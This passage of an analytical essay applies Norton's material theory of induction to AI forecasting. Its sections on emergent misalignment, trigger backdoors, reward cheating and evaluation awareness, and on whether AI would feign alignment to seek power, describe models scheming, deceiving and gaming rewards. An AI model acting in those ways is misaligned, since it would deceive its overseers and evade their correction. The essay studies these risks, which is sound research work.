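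An appeal to simplicity can't replace that estimate. A schemer could have a simpler aim than other models but would need more reasoning to act on it. Carlsmith thinks the simpler aim gives a schemer little advantage, since any capable model has to represent honesty, human values and reward anyway, and that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning is probably larger. This is a sensible argument against expecting scheming, but nobody has measured the two quantities it compares.

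### Emergent misalignment

Researchers can't yet read a large model's aims directly, but they can train it on one kind of behaviour and see what else changes. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they call *emergent misalignment*, which they first reported in 2025. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws but no warning about them. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions. The rate after such training was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

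What generalises depends on how one describes the training data, as it did with Curie's crystals. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers spreads. "Writes insecure code" is the wrong description, because the same code had no such effect when the user in each example had asked for it, say for teaching. They also produced the effect with number sequences written by a model that had been told to be evil. These sequences often included numbers such as 666.

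But a person reading the training data can't always recognise the danger. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that number sequences from a misaligned model could make another model misaligned even after researchers removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose using a fact that a forecaster could measure before the harmful training begins, namely how far a prompt is from the average training example in the model's internal activity. They tested 822 prompts and found that the closer a prompt was to that average, the worse the model behaved on it after training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and bad behaviour was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before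 training. Misaligned answers were also 52.5% less common on average when the data presented the same content as code instead of as advice.

The correlation is between averages for groups of up to 20 prompts, so it would predict behaviour on a single prompt less well. Distance also indicates where misconduct will appear but not whether training will cause any. Examples of secure code are presumably about as close to the test prompts as examples of insecure code, but training on secure code didn't make models misaligned. A forecaster would therefore need to know both what a model learns from the data and how close the data are to the situations of interest.

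The effect has appeared in many models and with many kinds of data, including bad medical advice and reckless sports recommendations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reproduced the effect but found it brittle. A few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. With the lengths matched, the researchers could repeatedly switch models between misalignment and alignment.

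These experiments also provide some evidence about which solutions gradient descent tends to find in large models. A model could fit the insecure-code data by writing insecure code and behaving well otherwise. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) changed the training schedule to look for better-behaved solutions of this kind, but found no strong examples among models that fitted the narrow data equally well. Other schedules or larger searches might succeed, but so far the broadly misaligned solution seems easier to reach.

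Together, these studies strongly support the modest prediction that training a chat model like these on thousands of covertly harmful answers will probably make it misbehave on some other questions, especially ones that resemble its training data. The studies give little support to any particular rate of misbehavior, since changes in format and length affect it so much.

These results don't support a prediction that the model will scheme. Betley and colleagues describe the misconduct as "non-goal-directed", and a schemer is unlikely to say openly that AI should enslave people. But they also trained models that misbehave only when a message contains a trigger, such as a particular word. Networks can therefore learn the kind of abrupt change that Belrose and Pope expect them to avoid, at least when the training examples teach it.

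### Cheating on rewards, and character in new situations

Few developers would deliberately train a product on insecure code, but they can reward cheating by accident. For example, if they score a model's code by running tests on it, the model may learn to tamper with the tests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined whether learning to cheat in this way leads to broader misalignment. After training on examples of reward cheating, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers on the main test. But an internal feature linked to toxic personas became more active, which suggests a change too slight for that test to detect.

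Betley et al. and Li et al. both cite other work in which reward cheating led to broader misalignment. The evidence therefore supports checking any model that has learned to cheat, but it is too mixed to support predicting that a particular model will misbehave more widely.

Developers also train models to be honest and harmless, and hope that this character will hold in situations the training didn't cover. The Llama experiment in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* gives a reason to doubt that it will, because good behaviour on one test did not indicate good behaviour on another. Before its harmful training, the model gave no misaligned answers on the first test and had an average alignment score of 98.7, but it scored only 56.3% for honesty on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

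After the harmful training, the model's honesty score fell to 46.2%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity in the direction associated with honesty. The score rose to 79.4%, well above where it started, but 24.2% of the model's answers on the alignment test were still misaligned. Honesty and harmlessness seem to be partly separate in this model, so a forecaster would need evidence about each.

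Nobody has a general figure for how often AIs keep to the character they were trained to have. The safety lab Apollo Research (2025) found in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations* that GPT-5 deceived less often than the earlier model o3, but that the goals in its instructions strongly influenced whether it deceived. OpenAI has seen that, by the end of capabilities-focused training, models reason elaborately about whether they are being tested and what the test rewards. In some scenarios, this reasoning made it hard for the researchers to tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment test, or in training at all. These observations show that models already do some of the reasoning a schemer would need, but not how often that reasoning would lead to scheming.

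### Whether almost any aim gives a reason to seek power

The counting argument assumes that power would help with almost any aim. Part of this assumption is a claim about rational agents. Someone who wants to cure cancer, make paperclips or write poems can usually achieve more with more money, time and allies. If an agent has an aim that extra resources would serve, knows this, consistently chooses whatever serves the aim best, and can get the resources with little effort or risk, it will try to get them. This claim is close to a deduction, and experiments on neural networks can't refute it.

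The words "almost any" depend on another count. Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which leaves nine other outcomes open. If every ranking of the ten outcomes is equally likely, the agent's favourite is among the nine 90% of the time. But training doesn't make every ranking equally likely. Developers who reward a model for stopping when told are trying to produce the preference that would be rare if all rankings were equally likely.

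An agent that values power also needn't gain by feigning good behaviour. Suppose that pursuing its aim openly is worth B to it. If it feigns, there is a chance s that its aim survives training, and then a chance e that it gains power, which is worth V. Leaving other costs aside, feigning is the better choice only if

s × e × V > B

If s is 50% and e is 10%, power has to be worth more than 20 times as much as open pursuit. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time might meet this condition, but an agent that cares only about the current task would not, because power after the task ends is worth nothing to it.

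Carlsmith doubts that s is high, because training may keep changing a model's aims even after it starts to feign. But s would matter less if different AIs had similar aims by default, or if they cooperated despite different aims, since a model could then benefit from another AI's power.

The argument therefore applies to a trained model only if the model's aims reach beyond the current episode, it pursues them consistently, and it understands its training well enough to plan around it. Belrose and Pope question whether a model would pursue its aims consistently. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argue that considering more plans would lead the system to ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating.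 It wouldn't lead the system to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling operations.

The example shows that a system can contain an explicit objective without pursuing it by every available means. It is less reassuring about an agent trained to complete month-long projects, because that training rewards planning ahead, gathering what it needs and working around obstacles. The argument therefore justifies a conditional prediction that a capable agent will tend to seek power when the downsides are small, if it has a consistent and far-reaching aim. That training will produce such agents is a separate prediction, and there is still little evidence for it.

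Carlsmith suggests that training on shorter tasks would reduce the risk. Developers could investigate this by training otherwise similar models on short and long tasks, then comparing how often each acquires money, access or computing power that its task doesn't require.

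## Checking that a fact carries over, and choosing between rival projections

A warranting fact found in present systems supports a prediction about advanced AI only if advanced AI belongs to the fact's domain, and nobody can check this by examining a system that doesn't exist. If developers found that today's models seek power more often after training on long tasks, a forecaster would still have to show that more capable models do too.

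### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which uses examples from biology and social science. Toxicologists give a substance to rats to learn whether it causes cancer in people. The inference is good if rats and people respond alike in the ways that matter. But to establish that, toxicologists seem to need to know how people respond, and if they knew that, they would not need the rats.

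If researchers assumed that rats and people are alike until someone found a difference, extrapolation would be easiest to justify where they know least, because nobody would have found any differences there. Trott makes this point in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book.

Steel's way out is *comparative process tracing*. The paper that proposed it, *Models and mechanisms*, holds that a method of extrapolation has to work even when the two cases differ in causally relevant ways, and has to get by on limited information about the new case. The method has three steps:

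1. Work out the chain of causes in the known case.
2. Find the stages at which the new case is likely to differ.
3. Compare the two cases at those stages only, preferably at a late stage that every earlier influence has to pass through.

If a change at the start of the chain reaches the late stage in both cases, any differences in the intermediate stages haven't blocked it, so nobody needs to examine them.

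Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by mould. They caused liver cancer in rats but showed no such effect in mice, so researchers needed to know which animal people resemble. The researchers couldn't ethically feed aflatoxins to people, but they could compare how each species breaks the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and people did not. A product of the poison then attached to DNA in rat liver cells and caused a particular kind of mutation, which also appeared in human cells grown in the laboratory. The rat was therefore the better guide, and researchers could conclude this without tracing the whole process in a human body.

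Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that this success doesn't help much with predictions. People had already eaten aflatoxins and developed liver cancer, and the researchers wanted to know whether aflatoxins or hepatitis B had caused it. A forecaster often can observe neither the cause nor the effect. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and an official wants to know whether they will do so in another. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and some people use them for fishing instead. If nobody in the second region has ever had a net, data from that region can't show how people there would use one.

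Khosrowi suggests studying the parts of the process that are already present. The official could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents what they would do with a net, though people may misjudge their own behaviour or have reasons to misreport it. Some parts of the process can also be studied early with advanced AI, such as smaller models trained in the same way, or a new model in the first days of its training. Interviews are less promising, because a schemer would have a strong reason to lie if asked how it would act with more power.

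### A test on language models

Language models relate tokens to one another with components called attention heads. Some heads attend mostly to the token just before the current one, which helps predict the next token. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for these "1-back" heads in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine separately trained copies of each.

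The heads appeared in all four model sizes after roughly 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. One curve relating attention to training time accounted for 95% of the variation across all the models. The larger models formed the heads somewhat earlier and more sharply. The heads' location in the network varied much more. So a forecaster who had studied only the smallest model could have correctly predicted that larger ones would form such heads early in training, but would often have been wrong about where.

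The successful prediction has a plausible warranting fact, which is that every model trained to predict text gains from looking at the previous token. Developers could also check early in training whether a new model belongs to the domain, by looking for the heads at two billion tokens, less than 1% of the 300 billion on which each Pythia model trained. But the Pythia models share their data and basic design, and a future system is most likely to differ in those respects. Trott also measured where the heads attend, which doesn't yet establish what they do for the model.

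This method is harder to apply to predictions about aims. If misconduct always passed through one internal feature, such as the one linked to toxic personas in GPT-4o, developers could watch that feature in a new model and ignore the rest of the chain. But a more capable model might misbehave by another route. To rule that out, developers would have to know how the model produces misconduct, which puts them back in the circle. Khosrowi notes that the philosopher Julian Reiss has questioned whether even the aflatoxin researchers escaped it.

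### How far the prediction reaches

A forecaster who can't compare mechanisms can at least measure how far a prediction goes beyond the evidence. METR's tasks take people up to about 30 hours, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Over that range, difficulty for AI rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people need, but the paper finds no prior reason for this to continue. For longer tasks, difficulty might rise steeply or hardly at all. A working month is more than five times as long as METR's longest task, and a working year is 67 times as long.

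*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to both lengths and gets a range of dates for each by refitting the line to 10,000 random resamplings of the models. The paper warns that these ranges leave out uncertainty about METR's sample of tasks. They would be just as narrow if month-long tasks turned out to be far harder than the trend implies, so they aren't margins of error for the date when AI can do a month's work.

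Distance in time matters as well. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took the cost records of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and repeatedly forecast later costs from earlier ones. In their model, the logarithm of a cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the steady amount from m yearly changes and predicts τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to

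τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the rate of change. They are equal when τ = m, which means the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back. Beyond that point, misjudging the rate is the larger source of error. With the six years of data METR had in 2025, the typical error six years ahead is 3.2 times the typical error one year ahead.

Farmer and Lafond's success is compatible with the material theory, even though they forecast costs without any information about why each one fell. They relied on a fact about a domain, having established by testing that the costs of improving technologies follow the pattern their method assumes. They had excluded 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. Nobody has shown that AI benchmark scores belong to the same domain. The second term requires fewer assumptions, because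 an error in the estimated rate causes a larger forecast error the further ahead the forecast goes, whatever the quantity.

### Whether anyone knows the mechanism

Two explanations can fit the past equally well and still imply different futures. Under the generalised version of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, whereas under Wright's law it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If production grows exponentially, both laws give the same curve. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts from the two laws nearly always erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, and that Wright's law did only slightly better.

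The laws give different predictions when production stops growing at its old rate, and AI forecasters face a similar choice. Suppose METR's time horizon is proportional to some power of training compute, and has doubled every seven months because compute grew fourfold a year. If compute then grows only 2.6-fold a year, the horizon will grow at ln 2.6 / ln 4, or 69%, of its old rate, and will take ten months to double. A forecaster who only extends the trend over time will still predict a doubling every seven months.

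Developers can inspect every line of a neural network's code and every parameter, which should make its mechanisms easier to find. Yet *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that theory often predicts little outside scaling laws. Results can be so sensitive to the set-up that researchers can't tell a lasting property of a method from an accident of one configuration. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general.

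### Whether the prediction changes the conditions

Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone gained, including labourers who owned little land. But landowners now had to harvest quickly to plant the next crop, so they rented combine harvesters and hired fewer people. Someone who used the first good seasons to predict higher wages would have relied on an arrangement between landowners and labourers that the project was undoing.

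Steel calls such a project a structure-altering intervention. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) connects this idea with the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a model that forecasts well in the short run can fail once a new policy changes how people make decisions. Advanced AI could alter structures in the same way if it took over running hospitals or firms.

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models largely drafted and people checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that developers may train for whatever benchmark forecasters watch, so that scores rise faster than ability. They also point out that the companies predicting the earliest dates are often the ones investing most. Their spending follows from the forecast and helps bring it about, so it isn't independent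 evidence that the forecast is right.

### What would show early that a prediction is failing

A forecaster should decide in advance which observations would count against a prediction. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI completes several-week software projects by itself or automates more than half of AI research.

Such a sign is useful only if someone can observe it. If METR's horizon starts at 12 hours, doubling every seven months gives about 22 hours after six months, while doubling every three months gives 48. METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours, so METR can't properly measure the result that the faster rate predicts. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's practice of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours, which removes the newest evidence from the fit. The paper also fits a trend to earlier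 models and compares it with later ones. This is a fair test of how well the trend held in the past, but as the paper says, it can't validate the future path.

### Norton's study of stock-market prediction

These checks can eliminate a bad projection, but several incompatible ones may survive. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton examines a contest of this kind among people who predict share prices. Each of four schools starts from its own founding hypothesis:

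- *Fundamental analysis*: each share has an intrinsic value, and its price eventually moves towards that value.
- *Technical analysis*, or chart reading: traders' psychology leaves recurring patterns in prices, so the start of a pattern predicts the rest.
- *The random walk*: successive price changes are independent, and follow a probability distribution with a finite mean and variance.
- *Fractal analysis*: the same statistical rules govern price changes over days, months and years.

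The hypotheses lead to different conclusions from the same evidence. If a price has formed three peaks with the highest in the middle, a chart reader expects it to fall. A random-walk theorist thinks the peaks don't help predict the next move, and a fundamental analyst wants to see the company's accounts.

Norton argues that facts about the market, rather than general rules of inference, must decide between the schools. The schools already criticise one another on factual grounds. In the usual version of the random walk, a daily change of more than six standard deviations should happen about once in two million years of trading, but markets crash far more often. This counts in favour of fractal analysis, which allows for large jumps. The investor Warren Buffett listed nine funds that had looked for undervalued shares and beaten the market by wide margins, some of them for decades. Random-walk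 theorists reply that, with so many funds in the market, a few will succeed by luck. Buffett answers that he had picked out these investors before most of their success.

Chart readers have attracted the most ridicule. In 1925 the statistician Frederick Macaulay reportedly plotted several thousand coin tosses and got something that looked like a share chart, with all the familiar patterns. Norton doesn't think such demonstrations refute chart reading, because a poor method can still reach a true conclusion. The evidence on whether people can tell real charts from random ones is also mixed. Analysts failed to tell them apart in a 1978 experiment, but players in a 2010 game quickly learned to do it when they got immediate feedback.

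A deeper objection is that traders eliminate a profitable pattern by exploiting it. If prices always rose after New Year, traders who noticed would buy before Christmas, which would move the rise to December. Others would then buy earlier still, until no profit was left. Benjamin Graham and David Dodd used this argument to support fundamental analysis in 1934, and Burton Malkiel later used it to support the random walk. Norton finds it impressive but not decisive, because it depends on unstated assumptions that only a study of actual prices can test. A 2007 study claimed to find statistically significant information in two of three chart patterns.

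The objection applies to only some AI forecasts. A model's loss doesn't depend on what anyone expects it to be, so a scaling law can still hold after it becomes widely known. But a forecast that criminals will exploit a certain weakness in 2028 may fail because people read it and fix the weakness.

Norton expects such contests to be unstable, like a pencil balanced on its tip. If price changes prove independent for some shares, they are probably independent for others too, provided the same mechanisms move prices across the market. Each success for the random walk then makes the next more likely and weakens the case for chart reading. Rival approaches can also merge, as the random walk and fractal analysis largely have, or divide the field. Fundamental analysts could keep long-term predictions based on company accounts and leave short-term ones to the others.

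Norton admits, however, that the contest has lasted for decades and has little hope of ending. He suggests social reasons, such as a steady supply of new traders who know only one system. But the evidence may also be too weak to settle the contest within any investor's career, even if it could do so in principle. Suppose a fund's skill adds 2 percentage points a year to its return, while luck typically moves the return by 10. Over n years, luck moves the average by about 10/√n points, so the effect of skill takes a hundred years to become twice as large as that of luck.

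### Four ways of forecasting AI

Sarma and colleagues divide experts into those who expect scaling to be enough, those who think AI needs new methods, and those who doubt that AI will transform the economy quickly. If we instead sort forecasts by the hypothesis they are founded on, as Norton does for share prices, we get four approaches.

| Approach | Founding hypothesis | Finding that would count against it |
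|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | The causes of past progress on a measure will continue, and the measure tracks the ability of interest | Several new models in a row fall well below the trend, or scores keep rising while performance on real projects stalls |
| Growth modelling | The formula that relates research effort to progress still holds when AI does the research | A company greatly increases its AI research labour and progress does not speed up |
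| Limits on adoption | Human and organisational change, more than capability, sets the pace of economic effects | AI transforms a heavily regulated industry within a year or two of becoming able to |
| Mechanism-based scepticism | Existing methods lack something that general ability requires, and scale won't supply it | A larger model built by the same methods does what the sceptics said it could not |

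Some of these approaches can apply to different questions, so they need not conflict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher is predicting when a capability will exist and the economist is predicting when it will change the economy. Trend extrapolation and mechanism-based scepticism do conflict when they concern the same ability. Growth modelling conflicts with forecasts based on limits to adoption only if faster research also produces AI that can remove those limits.

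Sceptics need a warranting fact as much as optimists do. LeCun argues that models that generate one token at a time can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack an internal model of the world, sensory contact with it, and the ability to plan. To test this claim, someone has to specify which tasks require these things, then check whether language models fail at them.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) reports experiments comparing systems that learned only from evidence they had generated themselves with systems that received independently verified observations. The first group stayed perfectly consistent with their own evidence, but their accuracy on outside data hardly changed, ending at 54%, and they recovered the true mechanism only 2.1% of the time. The second group kept improving. This is a reason to doubt that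 an AI can improve itself by studying its own output, but not that it can improve by running experiments or having a computer check its proofs, since both give it verified information from outside. The paper says its results need wider testing to see whether they generalize.

Agreement between different forecasting approaches may be weaker evidence than it seems. Sarma and colleagues report that between 2020 and early 2026 the median date for artificial general intelligence on Metaculus moved from about 2070 to about 2033, and that expert surveys and compute-based models moved earlier too. They think this consistency makes the evidence stronger. But the forecasters all see the same benchmark results and new AI models. If those mislead one group, they will probably mislead the others, much as forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law tend to be wrong together.

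### Whether the contest will end in time

Predictions about shares can be tested every day, yet a century of results hasn't settled which school of forecasting is right. AI forecasters have far fewer results to learn from, but they are looking for much larger differences than a fund's 2 points a year. Over twelve months, a horizon that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold, while one that doubles every seven months grows about threefold. Another year of good measurements could distinguish these rates before most predictions about month-long or year-long tasks can be tested.

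Growth modellers have less time. In the earlier example of fully automated AI research, where efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, four doublings take about 15 months if r is 1.2, 18 months if it is 1, and 22 months if it is 0.8. With ordinary measurement noise, it could easily take all four doublings to tell which value is right. By then, if r is 1.2, software is already sixteen times as efficient and more than half the time to a thousandfold gain has passed.

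The dispute about adoption should be easier to settle for existing systems, because a forecast that adoption will take decades leaves years to check it against what happens in hospitals and factories. There can be no such evidence about systems that could reorganise a firm by themselves until those systems exist.

Sceptics can also keep a contest going by changing their hypothesis. If a language model plans well, a sceptic may say that the missing ingredient was contact with the physical world all along, not planning. Norton allows a school to revise its founding hypothesis in response to evidence, and to hold the new one provisionally while it looks for support. But the old hypothesis's support doesn't carry over to the new one, and the sceptic has to say again what would count against it. The same applies to an optimist who postpones a missed date by two years.

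Forecasters who want an answer sooner will have to produce the evidence themselves. For instance, METR or others could build and time month-long tasks before models can complete them.

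## What to say when no fact warrants a prediction

Until someone finds the relevant evidence, officials and journalists will keep asking forecasters questions that no known fact can answer. Many forecasters reply with a probability. Norton thinks any probability needs a warrant, even the 50% that can seem modest when a forecaster has no reason to expect either a yes or a no.

### Neutral support

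In *Cosmic Confusions*, Norton (2010) distinguishes evidence that fails to support a claim from evidence that supports its denial. Probabilities blur this distinction because the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to one, so a forecaster with no evidence either way can't give both a low number.

A probability of one half needs a fact to warrant it, as any other probability does. For a fair coin, that fact is that the mechanics of tossing favour neither side. The same mechanics warrant the conclusion that ten tosses will all come up heads about once in a thousand tries. Now suppose someone has no evidence on ten unrelated questions about AI. If they treat each question as a separate toss of a fair coin, they get odds of about a thousand to one against ten yeses, with no evidence to support those odds.

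Norton's term for the state in which no fact warrants a prediction is "completely neutral support". He develops the idea at length in *Why Not Bayes*, a chapter of his 2021 book. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, similarly distinguishes risk, where we can use probabilities, from uncertainty, where we can't. He treats uncertainty as our default state and calls getting from there to risk a "cognitive achievement".

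### Cutting the same question two ways

The economist John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle of indifference, showed that giving equal probabilities to outcomes we have no grounds to choose between can lead to contradictions. Suppose a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we know nothing else about him. Each country gets a probability of one third. But if we group the options as France or the British Isles, France gets one half.

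Questions about AI have the same problem. Suppose someone has no evidence on whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century.

- They divide the future into catastrophe and no catastrophe. Each gets one half.
- They divide it into catastrophe through misuse, catastrophe through loss of control, catastrophe through war, and no catastrophe. Each gets one quarter, so the probability of a catastrophe is three quarters.

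Only the description has changed. With n kinds of catastrophe and one good future, the probability of catastrophe is n/(n + 1), so listing nine kinds gives 90%. Listing three kinds of good future and one catastrophe gives 25%.

What Norton calls the inductive disjunctive fallacy is treating neutral support for each of many possibilities as strong support for the claim that one of them is true. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen reasoned this way to explain why anything exists. He argued that only one possible world has nothing in it and infinitely many have something, so the probability of nothing existing is zero. The strict counting argument for scheming has the same fault.

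Norton finds it far-fetched that one way of dividing the outcomes is the right one, as a defender of probabilities could say. He uses an example from Richard von Mises in which neither of two descriptions is better than the other. A glass holds wine and water, and all we know is that the ratio of wine to water is between 1/2 and 2. If we spread probability evenly over this range, two thirds of it lies above 1, so there is probably more wine than water. But the ratio of water to wine is also between 1/2 and 2, and if we spread probability evenly over that ratio instead, there is probably more water. Swapping the words "wine" and "water" turns one description into the other, so no feature of either can justify preferring it.

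Forecasters face a less symmetrical version of this problem whenever they can measure progress in two ways. Suppose they know only that AI's time horizon doubles every 3 to 12 months. If they spread probability evenly over the doubling time, the chance that it is under 6 months is one third. If they spread it evenly over the number of doublings per year, which is between 1 and 4, that chance is two thirds.

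Most writers blame the principle of indifference for these contradictions. In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) considers the principle a platitude and blames the assumption that degrees of belief must be probabilities. Without that assumption, the principle leads to a single consistent answer. Let [C] be the support for a catastrophe, and [M] the support for a catastrophe caused by misuse.

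1. Nothing favours either claim over its denial, so [C] = [not-C] and [M] = [not-M].
2. A claim has at least as much support as any claim that entails it. M entails C, so [M] ≤ [C]. Also, not-C entails not-M, so [not-C] ≤ [not-M].
3. By step 1, the second inequality becomes [C] ≤ [M]. The two claims therefore have equal support.

The same reasoning gives a single value, which Norton writes as I, to every claim that is neither certain nor impossible. These values don't add up as probabilities do. "Misuse or loss of control" has support I, just as "misuse" and "loss of control" each do, so the support no longer depends on how anyone divides the outcomes.

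Someone who is completely ignorant about a question can't learn by Bayes' theorem, as Norton acknowledges, so more data will help only if they also find a fact that connects the data to the question. But few forecasters are that ignorant. Norton's framework lets someone with a little evidence say that one outcome is better supported than another without assigning a probability to either.

### Bets, ranges and scores

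Bayesians reply that people have to act, and that sensible action requires probabilities. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring beliefs by bets. If someone thinks £q is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if a claim is true, q is their degree of belief in the claim. If a person's prices break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can combine bets into a "Dutch book", which makes the person lose money whatever happens.

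Norton shows that neutral support is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will happen. Someone who regards each as no better or worse supported than its denial might accept an even bet of £1 on each. They would then win one bet and lose two, for a certain loss of £1. Norton concludes that this person should refuse the bets rather than change their beliefs. The loss also depends on who offers the bets. The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that a benevolent bookmaker could use the same faulty prices to guarantee the person a gain.

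Everyone has to have some policy on AI, since doing nothing is also a choice. Norton accepts that some circumstances force people to use betting odds. Insurers have to quote premiums and traders have to quote prices, and facts about their business then warrant reasoning with probabilities. But the aim of betting is gain rather than true belief, so a number that is useful for setting a premium need not measure how strongly the evidence supports a claim.

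This answer seems right to me for insurers only if "useful" has its own support, and governments usually need less than a price.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $50 billion. On average, it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 2%. An official who buys it acts as if the chance is above 2%, but doesn't have to decide whether it is 5% or 50%.

Many Bayesians don't claim that their starting probabilities measure evidential support. In a review of Norton's book, Peden notes that subjective Bayesians consider mere opinion an adequate basis for them. On Peden's reading, Norton's deeper objection is that our background knowledge should support the reliability of any inductive rule we use, including the rule for updating those opinions. Subjective Bayesians can reject that requirement, but then a stated probability is mainly information about the forecaster,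 and the audience still needs a reason to adopt that probability.

Other Bayesians represent ignorance by a range of probabilities. In Peter Walley's system, someone who knows nothing gives every uncertain claim a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. *Why Not Bayes* accepts this as equivalent to neutral support, but denies that such systems can cover every kind of induction. A related proposal uses the set of all possible probability assignments, but updating every member on new evidence leaves us with the same set, so we never learn anything. Forecasters avoid this by starting with a narrower range, such as 5% to 30%, but then they need one fact to exclude 4% and another to exclude 31%.

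The reply based on forecasting records is harder to dismiss. Forecasts are commonly measured by the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question, while someone who says 80% scores 0.04 when the event happens and 0.64 when it doesn't. Forecasters who do well over hundreds of questions must be using information that bears on the answers.

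The material theory can accommodate this success. A forecaster's long record of accurate answers to one kind of question is a fact about a domain, and it can warrant trust in their next answer of that kind, even if nobody knows how they do it. Trusting them on other kinds of question requires a further reason.

### Dawid's domes

If forecasters can succeed without stating a warranting fact, perhaps some inductions don't need one. The philosopher Richard Dawid argued for this view in 2015, using an example Norton had invented for another purpose.

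A point mass rests on top of a perfectly smooth dome. Norton chose the dome's shape so that, at a distance r from the top, the mass accelerates at √r in suitable units. One solution to Newton's equations is that the mass stays at the top forever. Another is that it stays there until some time T and then slides off, with

r = (t − T)⁴ / 144

The mass on the dome can start moving at any time T and in any direction. The physics determines which motions are possible, but not how probable they are. A physicist could borrow the law of radioactive decay, but that law includes a time constant. If the constant is a millisecond, the mass will almost certainly move within 7 milliseconds, and if it is a thousand years, the chance of movement in the first year is 0.1%. Norton points out that choosing a constant would add a physical fact that the dome doesn't have.

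Dawid asks us to imagine a hundred such domes, with the mass on each starting to slide after exactly 16.8 seconds. Most people would expect the same of the next dome, yet no fact in the physics warrants this. Norton replies that what they should expect depends on whether they still trust the physics. If they are sure that it is complete, the pattern is a coincidence, like twenty blacks in a row on a roulette wheel known to be fair, and they should not expect the next mass to slide at any particular time. If the pattern makes them suspect some further mechanism, that suspected mechanism guides their inference.

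Peden (2021) argues in *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* that the comparison with roulette fails. The gambler knows that the spins are independent and that black has a probability of one half, but the physics of the dome includes no such information. Peden instead defends Norton's theory with facts about how samples relate to populations.

Suppose there are 20,000 observed trials instead of a hundred, and that the total number of trials, past and future, is finite. Whatever share of all trials start at 16.8 seconds, more than 99% of the possible groups of 20,000 will have a share within one percentage point of it. That percentage is lowest, at about 99.5%, when the true share is one half. For groups of a hundred, it can be as low as about 24%. The observed trials are one such group of 20,000, and all of them started at 16.8 seconds. So probably at least 99% of all trials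 do, and the next one probably will too.

Peden argues that the warranting fact is local, because it concerns this population and some populations are too small to have groups of 20,000. The reasoning also requires "starts at 16.8 seconds" to be a property that scientists can sensibly generalise, and it fails if they know the sample is biased, for example because a laboratory assistant recorded only the trials that fitted the pattern.

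This is a good defence, but it brings Norton's theory closer to the formal theories he rejects. It relies mostly on arithmetic that holds for any large finite population. Peden also lets scientists treat a sample as representative until they learn of a bias, and Norton is suspicious of such defaults elsewhere. Peden accepts that the theory still needs an account of what cancels such an inference.

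For AI, the defence supports predictions about cases similar to those already observed. If a model completes 19,900 of 20,000 routine tasks, its owner can expect it to complete about 99.5% of similar ones. But results from existing models are a biased sample of results from all models, past and future, because they leave out models that nobody has built yet. Human survival so far is weak evidence about AI for the same reason, since no past year included a superintelligent system.

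### Two stated probabilities

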